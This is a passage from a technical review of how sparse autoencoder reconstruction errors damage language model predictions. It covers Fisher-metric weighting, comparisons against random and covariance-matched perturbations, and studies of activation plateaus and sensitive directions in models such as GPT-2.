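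The comparison also depends on the coordinates used for the activations, which have no effect on the model's behaviour. As Picozzi points out, applying any invertible linear map to a layer's activations and undoing it in the layers that read them would leave every prediction the same. In the example, stretching the first axis threefold would turn G into diag(1, 1, 0, 0), and the isotropic average would fall from 1.25 to 0.25. The harm done by any particular error would not change, but its length would, and so would the set of random errors of the same length. A finding that reconstructions do more harm than isotropic errors therefore partly reflects the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations.

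### What squared distance leaves out

The usual SAE objective minimises eᵀe, which ranks errors the same way as eᵀGe only if G is a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose, in the same example, that an activation differs from the mean by 1 on the first axis and by 2 on the second, and that the SAE can use only one latent. Representing the second axis leaves a squared error of 1, while representing the first leaves 4, so training favours the second. But the remaining error on the first axis increases the loss by 4.5, whereas the error on the second axis would have increased it by 2.

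Deshpande (2026) proves a related result in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* for linear probes, which are simple predictors fitted to activations. When the probes are refitted on reconstructions, two dictionaries with the same squared error and L0 can each preserve a probe that the other damages.

### Why cross-entropy has a first-order term

At one position, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − y, where y has a 1 for the token w that came next and 0 everywhere else. This is zero only if the model was certain of w, so to leading order the error changes the loss by

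(p − y)ᵀ J e

and the quadratic terms come after that. The first-order term can have either sign, which is how a splice can improve the prediction of a particular token. Halving the error halves this term and divides the quadratic ones by four, so for short errors it dominates. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same in practice. Adding the quadratic term to a linear prediction of the change in cross-entropy made almost no difference, whereas the quadratic term alone predicted the KL divergence well once the perturbations were long enough for the change to be measurable.

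If the next tokens follow the model's own probabilities, p − y averages to zero, and the cross-entropy increase again equals the KL divergence. On real text, p − y averages to the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The first-order term still averages to zero for random errors, because they are equally likely to point in opposite directions. It may not for a dictionary's errors, which can have a consistent sign. Shrinkage, for example, always makes the reconstruction too small.

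### Objectives that weight directions

G can also be written in terms of gradients. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of a next token with respect to the activation. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives G as the average of g gᵀ over next tokens, weighted by their probability under the model, so eᵀGe is the average of (g · e)² under the same weighting. One can estimate it by sampling a next token from the model, computing g for that token and squaring its inner product with the error e.

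In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that the length of a random perturbation only weakly predicted the change in GPT-2's cross-entropy, and that the effect could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The size of g · e, where g is the gradient for the actual next token and e is the perturbation, was generally a better predictor, especially in later layers and for short perturbations. Their Gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that chooses its K latents partly by value and partly by the gradient's estimate of their effect on the loss. It is still trained on squared error, because they found that putting gradients into the training loss tended to be unstable and compute-intensive.

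On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the Gradient SAE had a similar squared error to a TopK SAE with the same L0 but increased the loss slightly less, mainly when L0 was high. At an L0 of 32, 34% of its latents were dead (they had stopped activating), against 43% for the TopK SAE. The Gradient SAE's selection rule uses the gradient for the true next token, so an evaluation that keeps this rule gives the SAE information about that token. Zeng and colleagues ran their control for ScopeSAE because of the same worry.

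Deshpande trained SAEs with a penalty for disagreement between linear probes fitted to the activations and to the reconstructions. He trained three pairs on GPT-2 small after block 8, and the SAEs in each pair differed only in whether they had the penalty. The penalty reduced the disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% with essentially no change in squared error. The model's output did not improve comparably. The average KL divergence was shown only to be no worse, and the SAEs trained with the penalty did worse on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. The later layers have fixed weights, so they gain nothing from information that only a refitted probe could use. Deshpande says that his objective is not a Fisher metric.

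Mudarisov and colleagues trained on errors weighted by G, but without a dictionary. They compressed language models by replacing weight matrices with low-rank ones, then trained the compressed models to imitate the originals, with an added penalty on errors in the internal activations, weighted by their effect on the original's predictions. Over 14 matched pairs, the penalty lowered perplexity by an average of 21 when the main objective was reverse KL divergence, KL(compressed, original), and by 59 with a variant called skew KL. With KL(original, compressed), the order used for splices, it raised perplexity by an average of 38. The figures for that case are also hard to reconcile, because the paper lists eight of the 14 pairs as improvements but gives a median change for the worse. Average differences this large are possible only if some of the compressed models predicted very badly, so the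 results are weak evidence about errors as small as a good SAE's.

Steering adds a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour, and it allows a more direct comparison of G with plain distance. Wang and colleagues steered models towards a different verb form, such as "runs" for "run", using the vector that produced a set change with the lowest eᵀGe. Replacing G with the identity matrix raised the KL divergence on unrelated tokens by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 small and, at the early and middle layers of the larger models, 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in those two models, the difference was not significant.

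Calculating a separate G for every token takes a lot of compute. For image encoders, *JLD* (2026) averages JᵀJ over many images and positions to get one fixed matrix, and 64 directions account for 76.5% of its trace. An SAE could be trained with a fixed matrix of this kind, but the matrix would not capture how sensitivity changes with context.

None of these works trains an SAE on eᵀGe itself. Doing so would barely penalize errors in directions where G is near zero, so those errors could grow until the approximation no longer held. Keeping some weight on squared distance would prevent this. Training on the KL divergence directly, either end to end or in a short fine-tuning of a finished SAE, avoids the approximation but requires running the later layers during training.

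### Where the approximation fails

The formula ½eᵀGe omits terms that grow with the cube of the error's length, so it can be inaccurate for long errors, and an SAE's errors are not especially short. An FVU of 0.1 means that the typical error is 32% as long as the typical distance of an activation from the mean. When Picozzi removed single latents of an SAE on Pythia-410M in 303 trials, ½eᵀGe had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the resulting KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the latent's activation value. But removing one latent usually changes the activation much less than the whole reconstruction error does, and a rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right. In his steering experiments, the measured advantage of using G instead of plain distance was 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 times the predicted advantage for progressively larger interventions.

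G may still identify the right directions when it no longer gives the right size. Wang and colleagues built small artificial softmax models in which they could compute the least harmful displacement exactly. The median lengths of their steps were 82 to 1,183 times the maximum length at which their theory guarantees the quadratic formula, yet the direction computed from G still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact one. The agreement would probably be weaker in a real transformer.

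**Errors at many tokens.** Because a splice also lets errors at earlier tokens reach the current prediction, the formula needs one block Gₛᵣ for every pair of tokens s and r:

KL ≈ ½ Σₛ Σᵣ eₛᵀ Gₛᵣ eᵣ

The terms with s = r give the harm each error would do alone. The other terms describe how the errors combine, and they can increase or reduce the damage. These other terms average to zero when the errors are independent and random. If instead ten tokens carry the same error and the prediction responds to each in the same way, the logit changes add up and the KL divergence is 100 times that of one error, compared with 10 times on average for independent errors. An SAE that lacks a direction for the topic of a passage could make nearly the same error throughout it. A control that uses independent random errors of the same lengths lacks this consistency, so part of the extra harm in a full splice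 may come from how the SAE's errors line up across tokens.

G describes how the model responds to changes very close to x. If the output is nearly flat around x but changes abruptly farther away, as it does around activation plateaus, G is close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no harm even from an error that crosses the edge of the plateau.

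## Reconstructions against random perturbations of equal size

Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced GPT-2 small's activations with SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

### Gurnee's comparison

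The SAEs were Joseph Bloom's, openly released for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 latents for each of the activation's 768 entries. Gurnee ran them on about 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128. For a token with activation x and reconstruction x̂, he tried these substitutes:

- the reconstruction x̂ itself
- a random point at equal distance, x + εu, where ε = ‖x̂ − x‖ and u is a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions
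- a random vector at equal angle, which has the same cosine similarity to x as x̂ has (one version is as long as x, another as long as x̂)
- the original activation rescaled to the reconstruction's length, (‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖) x
- the reconstruction rescaled to the original's length, (‖x‖ / ‖x̂‖) x̂

Each run replaced the activations at every token in one layer with one kind of substitute. The effect was measured as the average KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. The random perturbation at each token had the same size, ε, as the reconstruction error at that token, so the two errors differed only in direction.

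Depending on the layer, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstruction as for a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The mean cross-entropy increase was 2 to 4 times as high. The whole distribution of KL divergences over tokens was higher for the reconstructions, so a few outliers do not explain the difference.

The equal-angle vectors raised the loss about as much as the equal-distance points. In 768 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector, so fixing the distance nearly fixes the angle too. For example, a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original and 95% of its length lies 0.312 of the original's length away. A random point at that distance has a cosine similarity of about 0.955.

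### Shrinkage and accumulation

The harm comes from the direction of the reconstruction and not from its overall length, even though the L1 penalty makes reconstructions too short. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely changed the predictions, with a KL divergence near zero. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original's length made the predictions slightly worse, which Gurnee attributes to a longer error. In the example above, stretching x̂ to full length likewise increases its distance from x from 0.312 to 0.316.

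These controls don't rule out every effect of the L1 penalty, though. Shrinkage lowers the values of the latents but leaves the decoder's bias b at full size, so a shrunken reconstruction tilts towards b as well as getting shorter. For example, if b = (3, 0) and a latent that should contribute (0, 4) is 10% too small, the reconstruction is (3, 3.6) instead of (3, 4), an error of 0.40. Rescaling the whole vector to the right length still leaves an error of 0.26. The latents may also shrink by different proportions, which no single factor can correct. A commenter on Gurnee's post raised this and proposed correcting each latent's scale separately before repeating the test. The reply accepted that inconsistent shrinkage was a separate possibility that the rescaling had not covered.

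Gurnee's other possible explanation for the gap was that errors accumulate across tokens. In a full splice, an SAE's errors may be correlated across tokens, while his random errors are independent. To test this, he replaced the activation at token 32 only, in 16,000 contexts, and measured the KL divergence there and over the next 16 tokens. Every substitute now produced a smaller KL divergence, but the reconstruction's was still more than twice the random point's at both token 32 and token 33. The one exception was token 33 at layer 11, the last layer, where at most one attention step remains to carry an error from one token to the next. The gap therefore exists even without errors that are correlated across tokens.

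For single tokens at position 48, he also drew 500 random points at the same distance from the layer 6 activation as the reconstruction, and compared the resulting KL divergences with the reconstruction's. Many reconstructions increased KL divergence about as much as the average random point, and many increased it far more. The average ratio therefore combines tokens where the SAE's error is about as harmful as a random one with tokens where it is much more harmful.

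### Attention outputs and an early repetition

Gurnee repeated the basic comparison on SAEs trained on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. The ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7, so at the low end the reconstruction caused slightly less KL divergence than noise. The change in length also explained more of the difference than it had in the residual stream. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because an attention SAE replaces only one layer's contribution. That is a good reason to expect a lower KL divergence with either substitute, but it is less clear why the ratio between them should be lower.

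Logan Riggs described a partial repetition in a comment on the post. He used SAEs on the MLP and attention outputs of layers 0 and 1 in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, and matched the random vectors by cosine similarity instead of distance. He got the opposite result at the attention output of GPT-2's layer 0, where the random perturbation produced a KL divergence of apparently about 2.6 nats, against 0.46 for the SAE. Riggs thought both results were right, because his SAE had a lower cosine similarity to the original activation there and the loss at that site rises steeply as the similarity falls. If so, the ratio depends on the quality of the SAE as well as the site, and a ratio measured at one error length may not hold at another.

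### Why isotropic noise is a weak baseline

Gurnee listed several explanations without settling on one. The first was that random errors might be a poor baseline. If activations occupy only 500 dimensions of a 1,000-dimensional space and the rest have little effect on the model, a random error would have about half its squared length in those other dimensions, while the reconstruction error might have less. Other explanations concerned the SAE. It might have had too little training, or the L1 penalty might have led it to drop features that are active on most tokens. For example, GPT-2's position embeddings take up about 20 dimensions, so representing a token's position accurately might use 20 latents before any represent the text.

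In the quadratic approximation this halves the harm, so errors spread evenly over the 500 occupied dimensions would look twice as bad as isotropic ones. The same argument can explain all of Gurnee's ratios. If GPT-2 small responded equally to k of its 768 dimensions and ignored the others, errors confined to those k dimensions would do 768/k times the harm of isotropic errors. A ratio of 2.2 requires k to be about 349, and a ratio of 4.5 requires about 171. The participation ratios of G that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small were all far lower, so the model is selective enough for this explanation to work. An ordinary SAE could therefore produce Gurnee's result if its errors were distributed across directions in the same way as the activations it learned from.

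Several commenters suspected the same. One argued that the gap might be mildly good news for SAEs, on the theory that later layers take an activation's inner product with many particular directions and filter out small values as noise. A random vector changes all of these inner products slightly, so it has little effect, while an error along a few of the model's own feature directions changes a few of them a lot. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got the latent values slightly wrong would then do more harm than random noise. The commenter was less sure what errors an SAE makes when it has also learned the directions imperfectly. Gurnee replied that this explanation seemed to imply extra harm at every token, whereas his 500-draw test had found many tokens with none.

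### Directions drawn from the spread of activations

One fix is to draw random errors that vary in the same directions as real activations. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (October 2024), Lee and Heimersheim compared five ways of choosing a random direction. For each, they moved the activation x to x + αd, where d is a unit vector and α is the length of the perturbation. Let a, a₁ and a₂ be artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and let h, h₁ and h₂ be real activations from other tokens.

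| Perturbation | Direction d, before scaling to length one |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | uniform over all directions |
| Covariance-matched difference | a − x |
| Covariance-matched mixture | a₁ − a₂ |
| Real difference | h − x |
| Real mixture | h₁ − h₂ |

Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had used the difference directions in an earlier study of GPT-2, and Lee and Heimersheim concluded that those were an unfair comparison. Moving from x towards a by a distance α gives

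x + αd = (1 − β) x + β a, with β = α / ‖a − x‖

so the perturbation fades out the original activation while it fades in the other one. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, two real activations are on average 81.59 apart. A perturbation of length 20 therefore replaces about a quarter of whatever distinguishes this token from the average token. Removing something the model is currently using tends to do much more harm than adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim connect this with a result by Jack Lindsey, who found that deleting an active latent changed the output far more than doubling it.

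Moving x along a mixture direction doesn't subtract any of x, because the direction is the difference h₁ − h₂ between two activations unrelated to x. The shared mean also cancels out. If activations are a bias plus a sum of features, each with its own direction, then h₁ − h₂ is a combination of feature directions. Some of these have a negative sign, which may have little meaning in the model.

Lee and Heimersheim applied perturbations of length 0 to 101 to the input to layer 6, at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text, and confirmed the comparison of random directions on 15 million tokens. At equal length, difference directions changed the output more than mixture directions, for both real and artificial activations. Covariance-matched mixtures changed it more than isotropic noise did, and by almost the same amount as real mixtures. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving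 towards a real activation changed the output more than moving towards an artificial one, and had taken this as a sign that the model responds specially to real features. Most of that gap disappears when neither direction subtracts x.

The mixture may be somewhat too gentle a control for SAEs, because a reconstruction error subtracts the part of x that the SAE failed to represent. For an SAE with an FVU of 0.1 and latent values scaled to minimise squared error, the cosine similarity between the error and the direction from x back to the mean is typically about 0.32. It averages zero for a mixture direction and is around 0.7 for a difference direction.

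### How much of the gap closes

A covariance-matched baseline can shrink the gap between the SAE's error and random noise. In the earlier four-axis example, the sensitivities were 9, 1, 0 and 0. The SAE's error, with half its squared length on the first axis, raised the loss by 2.33 units, against 1.25 for isotropic noise. If 40% of the activations' variance lies on each of the first two axes and 10% on each of the others, covariance-matched noise of the same length raises the loss by 2.0 units on average. The SAE's error is 87% worse than isotropic noise but only 17% worse than covariance-matched noise.

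The general formula gives the comparison a useful meaning. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations and, as before, S the second-moment matrix of the errors. For short errors and a single G, the reconstruction's harm divided by that of a covariance-matched mixture of the same length is about

[ tr(GS) / tr(GΣ) ] ÷ [ tr(S) / tr(Σ) ]

The second bracket is the FVU. The first is the same quantity with every direction weighted by how much the later layers respond to it. With an FVU of 0.1, a ratio of 1 means that the SAE also loses 10% of the weighted variance, and a ratio of 2 means that it loses 20%. Errors no worse than the mixture are a modest achievement, because the SAE still loses what the model uses at the same rate as everything else, and a dictionary designed to capture what the model uses should lose less of it.

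Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test with both mixtures added. They confirmed his finding that, at equal distance, the reconstruction changes the predictions significantly more than isotropic noise does. The mixtures' effects were generally much closer to the reconstruction's. At layer 6 the agreement was good for Bloom's SAE and for a set of ordinary SAEs with different L0 values, trained by Dan Braun and colleagues, but elsewhere it varied considerably. In Daniel Lee's forum post (2024) on the same experiments, the reconstruction's KL divergence was higher than the covariance-matched mixture's at some layers and lower at others. The real mixture did slightly more harm than the covariance-matched one at every layer.

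They present these comparisons as charts and state no ratios, so there is no corrected counterpart to Gurnee's 2.2 to 4.5. Their abstract says the errors are no longer pathologically high, but their results section is less firm and leaves the differences between layers as an open question. Later authors have stated the conclusion even more strongly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the effect disappears with a different random baseline. It also credits Heimersheim and Mendel with this finding, although Lee and Heimersheim rejected the difference directions those two used. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that most of the excess over isotropic noise in GPT-2 small comes from the uneven spread of activations and that some layers may have an excess of their own. Lee's post leaves open whether the baseline, the SAE or the layers cause the variation.

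### Extending the errors

Lee and Heimersheim varied the length of reconstruction errors, again from 0 to 101 at layer 6, while keeping the direction x̂ − x fixed. The KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. For ordinary SAEs, the curves were close to those for the covariance-matched mixture. The errors of SAEs with a lower L0 were more harmful because of their direction, not only their length.

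End-to-end SAEs behaved quite differently. Braun and colleagues had trained one kind to minimise the KL divergence caused by splicing it in, and another to also reproduce the activations at later layers, so that the spliced model computes its predictions in a similar way to the original. For both kinds, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, far from the covariance-matched curve.

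The training objective should produce the low part of the curve, because it pushes these SAEs' long errors into directions that the later layers ignore. The sudden rise shows that those directions are harmless only up to a certain perturbation length. Lee and Heimersheim report that the effect of L0 reverses between short and long perturbations for the end-to-end SAEs. However, they describe lower L0 as going with higher KL divergence in both ranges, so it is unclear which way the effect runs at short lengths. Lee suspects that the training objective causes the reversal, because for the simpler kind of end-to-end SAE it disappeared when he measured the change in the last layer's activations instead of the predictions.

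An end-to-end SAE can increase the loss less than every random baseline of the same error length and still leave out a large part of the activation. Its low ratio to random noise shows that the model tolerates the omission, which is all someone who only wants to preserve behaviour needs to know. It does not show that the latents describe the activation well.

### Extending the latents

Lee and Heimersheim also perturbed activations along the directions of single latents. For each token, they randomly picked a latent that fires on some text but not on the current sequence, and added its decoder direction at increasing lengths. This tests whether the dictionary's directions matter to the model, without using reconstructions.

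Every SAE's latents changed the output more than isotropic noise did. Some SAEs' latents also changed it more than the covariance-matched mixture did, while others changed it less. In all three families, SAEs with a lower L0 had latents with a stronger effect. Lee's post suggests that this may be only because sparser SAEs learn directions closer to those along which activations vary most.

Lee and Heimersheim compared an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 30.9, an end-to-end SAE with 27.5, and an end-to-end SAE trained to match later activations as well, with 31.4. The plain end-to-end SAE's latents had the weakest effect, although end-to-end training might be expected to find the directions that matter most for prediction. The ordinary SAE's latents had a stronger effect than the third SAE's at short lengths, but the gap shrank as the perturbations grew. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end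 training yields directions spread more evenly over the space, including parts that real activations seldom visit. Matching the SAEs by L0 may also be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents. All of these results are averages over tokens, and the advantage of the mixtures over isotropic noise was less clear in individual curves.

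### The question behind each baseline

Much of the disagreement about whether reconstruction errors are pathological comes from using different baselines. Splicing in a reconstruction can increase the loss more than one baseline perturbation and less than another, so results that seem to conflict can both be correct.

| Baseline, matched to the reconstruction error | Question that the comparison answers |
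|---|---|
| Original activation at the reconstruction's length | Does the loss of overall length explain the harm? |
| Isotropic random | Do the errors favour directions to which the model is more sensitive than it is on average over the whole space? |
| Covariance-matched mixture | Does the SAE lose what the model uses at a higher rate than it loses variance? |
| Real mixture | Does the answer hold when the random errors come from real activations, which are clustered, instead of normally distributed ones? |
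| Covariance-matched or real difference | Is the error worse than moving the same distance towards another activation, which removes part of this one? |

Isotropic noise is a reasonable baseline for testing whether squared error is a fair guide to the damage, because squared error treats all directions alike. By Gurnee's ratios, squared error calibrated on random noise underestimates the damage to GPT-2 small by a factor of 2 to 4.5. The covariance-matched mixture is suited to testing whether the SAE has a particular fault beyond its limited accuracy. With that baseline, the evidence for a fault is much weaker.

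A few activations with very large norms can distort the covariance used in the covariance-matched baselines, a problem isotropic noise does not have. If the activations at the first position lie ten times as far from the mean as the others, they account for about 44% of the total variance in sequences of 128 tokens. Many random errors would then point along one direction that hardly varies in ordinary text. Leaving the first position out of the covariance estimate avoids this.

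Neither study includes a random control that keeps the full pattern of the SAE's errors. One could take the SAE's error at another token, rescale it to the right length and add it to x. Such errors would favour the same directions as the real ones but would not depend on the activation they are added to. If they did as much harm as the true reconstruction, the harm would come from the directions that the SAE generally gets wrong. Any additional harm from the true reconstruction would come from how its error depends on the particular activation, as when the SAE drops a feature that the model needs at that token.

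### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Both studies used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and SAEs from early 2024 that mostly used an L1 penalty. No one seems to have published a repeat of the splice comparison, with either isotropic or covariance-matched noise, on dictionaries from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether the ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 hold for TopK SAEs or for models a thousand times larger.

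The closest recent work, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), tests directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. They rotated the activation towards each direction, which keeps its length constant, instead of adding a vector. Their strictest control, derived from the real mixture, is the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. They compared such controls with three sets of candidate features, including the directions of the 33 most active latents in an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection.

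They found that directions for concepts such as wealth and gender changed the output more than isotropic noise did. At every angle, this held for at least 63% of the 30 short prompts they tested. KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions. SAE latents also behaved differently from random directions, though by less than the concept directions did. The concept result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Isotropic noise is therefore probably a weak baseline in larger models too, but the experiments did not splice in a reconstruction, so they provide no ratio for one.

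Some recent figures allow a rougher check, which is to divide the KL divergence by the squared error. In the quadratic approximation, this ratio should be the same for two SAEs at the same site whose errors favour the same directions. Zeng and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.13 and a KL divergence of 109 for the TopK SAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, against 0.36 and 651 for a ReLU SAE. The ReLU SAE's squared error is 2.8 times as large and its KL divergence 6 times as large, so its ratio is about twice that of the TopK SAE. A Gated SAE gave nearly the same figures as the ReLU one.

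RouteSAE, an earlier method that also chooses a layer for each token, had a squared error of 0.17, larger than the TopK SAE's, but its KL divergence of 83 was lower. This may be partly due to the layers it chose, since the same error can do more harm at one layer than at another. For the ReLU and Gated SAEs, the excess could come from errors in more harmful directions or from longer errors, because harm need not grow in proportion to squared length once errors are long. Testing a random perturbation of the same size as each SAE's error, at the same layer, would separate the two explanations. Zeng and colleagues did not include this test, and Chanin's list of measures to report by default omits it, although Gurnee proposed in 2024 that every SAE evaluation include it.

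## Activation plateaus and sensitive directions

When an experimenter pushes one of a language model's activations steadily away from its normal value, the output often hardly changes at first and then changes sharply. The region around a real activation where changes barely alter the output is called an activation plateau. A sensitive direction is one in which a comparatively short push changes the output strongly. Both matter for a splice because the reconstruction error pushes the activation a certain distance in a certain direction. The quadratic approximation describes the output only very close to an activation, so it can't show where a plateau ends.

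### Pushing one activation

The experimenter takes the activation x at one token, usually the last token of a short text, and chooses a unit vector u. The simplest version replaces x with x + αu for larger and larger α, runs the remaining layers each time, and plots the change in output against α. Another version rotates the activation without changing its length:

x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

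where u is at right angles to x. A rotation by θ moves the activation a distance of 2‖x‖ sin(θ/2), so 40° corresponds to 68% of the activation's length.

The change in output can be measured as a KL divergence or as the distance between the original and altered activations at a late layer. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits, so its curve always starts out flat. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a step-like KL curve even for perturbations just before the unembedding, where no layers remain that could create a plateau. Distance at a late layer grows in proportion to a small perturbation, so a plateau appears as a gentle slope before a steep one.

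### The experiments of 2024

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream activation entering layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the second of its twelve layers, at the last token of ten-token texts. They started from either a real activation or an artificial one drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The KL divergence barely changed until real activations had been rotated by about 40°, but it began to rise immediately for artificial ones. They measured each curve against the output of its own starting point, where KL divergence has zero slope in both cases, so that flat start can't explain the difference.

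Their second experiment was the comparison of directions that Lee and Heimersheim later criticised. In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the post saying he had become less confident in the experiment's result. This doubt does not apply to the plateaus, where the comparison uses the same kind of direction and changes only the starting point.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed up with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2 and OLMo families. They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt, A, to its value on another, B, and measured

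d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F is everything from there to the last layer. In one pair, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the second ended in "in" instead of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, d(α) was flat near both ends, with one sharp jump in between. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in a cloud of "mist" and the other in a cloud of "dust", d(α)/d(1) rose almost in a straight line. They concluded that similar prompts share a stable region, their name for a plateau, while dissimilar ones lie in different regions.

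Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves for untrained models were nearly straight. They grew steeper in the middle during training, and they were steeper in larger models. Plateaus are therefore learned and don't result from the architecture alone. The regions are also large. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output of Qwen2-0.5B typically jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of units in its last MLP switched on or off. Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but name Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the measurement method.

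In April of that year, Lindsey reported that deleting an active latent does more harm than doubling it. According to the summary by Giglemiani and colleagues, reducing the latent's value also affected the output almost as much as removing it.

Deleting a latent's contribution and doubling it move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. The quadratic formula ½eᵀGe gives e and −e the same KL divergence, so the greater harm from deletion means that the formula fails for changes as large as a typical latent value. It also suggests that SAE errors are often of the more harmful kind, because omitting a feature makes the same change as deleting it, and L1 shrinkage reduces the values of the latents the SAE does use.

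### Error correction in superposition

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a prediction from the theory of superposition. Suppose a layer stores M features as unit vectors in n dimensions, with M much larger than n, and k of them are active with value 1. A neuron in the next layer can read feature j by taking the inner product of the activation with its direction dⱼ. It gets

fⱼ + Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

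The sum is interference from the other active features, whose directions can't all be at right angles to dⱼ. If the directions are random, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/n), which is 0.16 for k = 20 active features and n = 768 dimensions. In a model with 20,000 features, about 20 inactive features will then have readings above 0.5 by chance, as many as are active.

If a layer computed with the small false readings that interference produces, it would write false features into the residual stream, causing more interference in the next layer. A network can prevent this by ignoring small readings, for example by subtracting a threshold before applying a ReLU. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues argued in 2024 that any network that computes in superposition needs some error correction of this kind.

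A random push of length ε changes each feature's reading by only about ε/√n, or 0.036ε in 768 dimensions, while a push of the same length along dⱼ changes the reading of feature j by the full ε. If small changes in the readings have no effect, random pushes should have a longer plateau than pushes along features. Such a threshold would also explain why artificial activations lack a plateau, since their readings aren't split into a few large ones and many small ones. Heimersheim noted a complication, which is that random directions put through an SAE's encoder activated anywhere from 10 to 20,000 latents, most often around 30, though he wasn't sure the encoder was the right tool for this.

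A commenter under the post objected that the results can be explained without this theory. If a model predicts well, its output can't be very sensitive to small variations in the activation, because slightly different inputs with the same right answer produce slightly different activations. Training doesn't encourage similar stability around activations that never occur. Sensitive directions can be explained by assuming only that the model reads information along particular directions, since a random push is nearly at right angles to each of them. A model with fewer features than dimensions would behave the same way.

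Heimersheim accepted that the experiments don't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that good behaviour on familiar inputs still needs a mechanism. The distance between original and perturbed activations stays small at late layers too, so the plateaus aren't just an effect of the softmax. When he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random disappeared, so the layers in between produce it. The commenter's point still holds, because plateaus show that later layers suppress small deviations, and superposition is only one possible reason a network might learn to do this.

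### The MLPs build the plateaus

Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the mechanism in GPT-2 Large in October 2025. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, moved the activation from one to the other by rotation, and recorded the result at every later layer. For a late activation x and the two end points A and B, they plotted

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

which runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. For pairs with a plateau, each further layer flattened the two ends of the curve and sharpened the jump between them. Starting the interpolation at an earlier layer had the same effect. With a fixed number of layers between interpolation and measurement, plateaus formed at every depth, though earlier layers sharpened them more than later ones did.

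They then froze one type of component at a time by fixing its output at every layer to its average over the interpolation. Freezing the attention outputs changed the curves little, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each component, gave almost the same curves as the standard one, so normalisation isn't necessary for the plateaus either.

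The sensitivity of each MLP, measured by the size of its Jacobian, was low near the two end points and peaked at the jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim argue that these differences multiply from layer to layer. For example, if every layer stretches distances 1.2 times as much at the boundary as inside the plateau, the ratio is 2.5 after five layers and 38 after 20. A small, smooth variation in each MLP can therefore produce something like a step over a whole model. Their plots follow a few chosen prompt pairs, some of which have no plateau, so they are better evidence of how a plateau forms than of how common plateaus are.

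The model therefore takes several layers to absorb an error from a splice in the residual stream, whether later components cancel the error or the rest of the stream grows enough to make it unimportant.

### Single directions against mixtures

If plateaus alone can't support the theory of error correction, a more specific prediction might. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the model responds more to a perturbation along a single feature's direction than to one along a mixture of two features. If the model reacted only to the overall size of the perturbation, after scaling each direction by its sensitivity, it would respond equally to both.

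For each pair of directions, made perpendicular to each other and to the activation, they rotated the activation towards the first, the second and a range of mixtures. They recorded the plateau-breaking angle, at which the median change over their 30 prompts first exceeded a threshold. The threshold was half of the largest response along the less responsive direction of the pair. They fitted the angles with a model in which the response to a push v is

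R(v) = F( Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ )

Here the fᵢ are privileged unit directions, wᵢ is the sensitivity of each, and F is an increasing function. The exponent p measures how much the model favours single directions over mixtures. After scaling the two axes so that each direction alone breaks the plateau at a distance of 1, an even mixture of the two breaks it at

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

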